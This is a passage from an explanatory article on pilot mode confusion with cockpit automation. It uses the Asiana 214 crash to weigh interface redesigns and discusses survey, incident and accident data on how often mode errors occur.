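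Regulators sometimes require new cockpit functions. From 2026, the European Union's aviation safety agency requires newly delivered aircraft to have a system that warns crews when the aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. Overruns are easy to count, and the warning addresses them directly. There is no known comparable requirement for mode displays.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear. The radio beam that would normally have provided vertical guidance was out of service, so the crew was flying a visual approach. The captain at the controls was experienced but still training on the 777, and had previously flown the Airbus A320. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With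 Seawall* (2014), sets out the sequence:

1. The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected flight level change. The panel's altitude window held 3,000 feet, ready for an abandoned approach, and the aircraft was already below that, so the automation began a climb.
2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In this mode, that made the autothrottle change to HOLD, in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot has put them. Nothing was now controlling speed automatically.
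3. The pilot lowered the nose and flew towards the runway by eye. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.
4. At 500 feet the speed was correct, at 137 knots, but only because it was passing through that value on its way down. The engines were still at idle.
5. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were low and slow. They began to climb away below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to recover.

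The annunciator was accurate throughout. It showed flight level change and then HOLD, and the speed scale showed the speed falling. HOLD is a poor label for this state because a pilot could easily think it means the automation is holding the speed.

The flight director switches also had a hidden effect on the autothrottle. Switching both off would have returned it to controlling speed, but the crew had left one on. The 777's autothrottle could also add power automatically when the aircraft became too slow, but not while it was in HOLD. The pilot had expected it to add power, as the A320's would have. The NTSB judged that the complexity of these systems, and inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, had made a mode error more likely. It also blamed the crew's management of the descent, their poor monitoring of speed and their late decision to climb away.

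No one can say for certain whether another interface would have saved the flight, but some of the designs fit the sequence of events better than others. Boeing's redesigned panel would presumably have shown a climb to 3,000 feet as soon as the pilot selected the mode, and Hutchins's interface would have offered no symbol for a descent, because the selected altitude was above the aircraft. Either might have prevented the first mistake, though the pilot noticed that one anyway. After the second mistake, which was the deadly one, the green border that Li and colleagues tested would have disappeared from the most important instrument in the cockpit, because it surrounds the speed only while the automation controls it. Mumaw's interpreter display, if it worked as intended, would have shown that nothing was controlling the speed. Both would have helped only if a pilot looked inside during a visual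 landing.

A side view would probably have added little, since the lights beside the runway already showed the crew that they were too low. The surest remedy, more reliable than any of the new displays, was to make the autothrottle protect against low speed in every mode. The NTSB asked Boeing to develop this modification, and asked the FAA to review how the 777 controlled speed and use the results to make such interfaces more intuitive.

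### What the record can show

Two months after the accident, a government and industry working group sent the FAA its assessment of how crews use flight path automation, with 29 findings and 18 recommendations. The group had 34 members and drew on accidents, incidents, observations of normal flights and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations, according to the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2014). It found that mode confusion errors continued to occur. Seven years later, Etherington and colleagues still considered automation surprise and mode confusion "prevalent" in airline flying.

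More recent figures come from *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022), based on a June 2021 survey of 145 pilots, most of whom flew the Boeing 737.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Confusions in the last year of flying | None 33%; one to three 52%; four or more 15% |
| Phase most prone to confusion | Approach 36%; abandoned approach 23%; descent 22% |
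| Mode behind a confusion or surprise | The three VNAV modes together, 61% of answers |
| How the pilot found out | Noticed it personally, 113; a colleague pointed it out, 24; an alert, 2 |
| Effect on the flight | None, 81; vertical path needed correcting, 40; unstable or abandoned approach, 12 |

The average was 2.01 confusions per pilot per year. This figure treats each range of answers as a single number, such as two for "one to three", so the second decimal place is meaningless. The survey also misses confusions that pilots never noticed. Airbus pilots reported fewer confusions than Boeing pilots, but only 12 Airbus pilots responded, and Albano and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from the difference.

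VNAV was the main complaint in both the 1990s and 2021. This suggests that it has stayed difficult, which is unsurprising because its logic has changed so little. But the complaints do not show how often pilots get it wrong. Neither do studies that sort incidents by type, such as the two that Dubus and colleagues mention, one by Mumaw and one by Silva and Hansman, which look at what confused the crew and when. Designers can use these studies to decide where to start, but VNAV's share of the confusion could stay constant while the total fell by half.

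Counting incident reports does not solve this, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = flights × mode errors per flight × share of errors that crews report

Suppose crews make one mode error in every 1,000 flights and report a tenth of them. A million flights then produce 100 reports. Later, traffic doubles, a better interface halves the error rate, and a campaign persuades crews to report a fifth of their errors. Two million flights now produce 200 reports, twice as many as before, even though each flight is half as likely to include an error.

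The Brazilian survey has a similar weakness. It asked about a year when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so two confusions may have come from far fewer flights than usual, flown by pilots who were out of practice.

Accident rates take the number of flights into account, but they don't measure how often mode errors occur. According to Airbus, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 90% lower for fly-by-wire aircraft with automatic protections than for other airliners, but the two groups also differ in age, engines, training and the period in which they flew. The protections may also prevent mode errors from ending in crashes without making the errors less common.

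No known published study has compared mode errors in airline service before and after an interface change. Sarter found little data on how the growth of cockpit information has affected pilots' performance. The closest thing to such a comparison is in Airbus's brochure, where an unnamed airline credits the Soft Go-Around function, which uses less thrust when a crew abandons a landing, with a significant reduction in "level bust events", in which an aircraft flies through its assigned altitude. The brochure gives no figures, and gentler acceleration could explain the improvement even if pilots understood the modes no better.

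A proper comparison looks feasible. Airbus already reports from service data that a software update has cut autopilot disconnections caused by system failures by 70%. Aircraft record disconnections automatically. They can't record a pilot's mistaken belief, but flight data does show missed altitudes, late descents and modes that a crew selects and cancels within seconds. Many airlines fly the same aircraft type with and without a given update, so they could compare the rate of these events per thousand flights in each group, ideally with the same pilots flying both.
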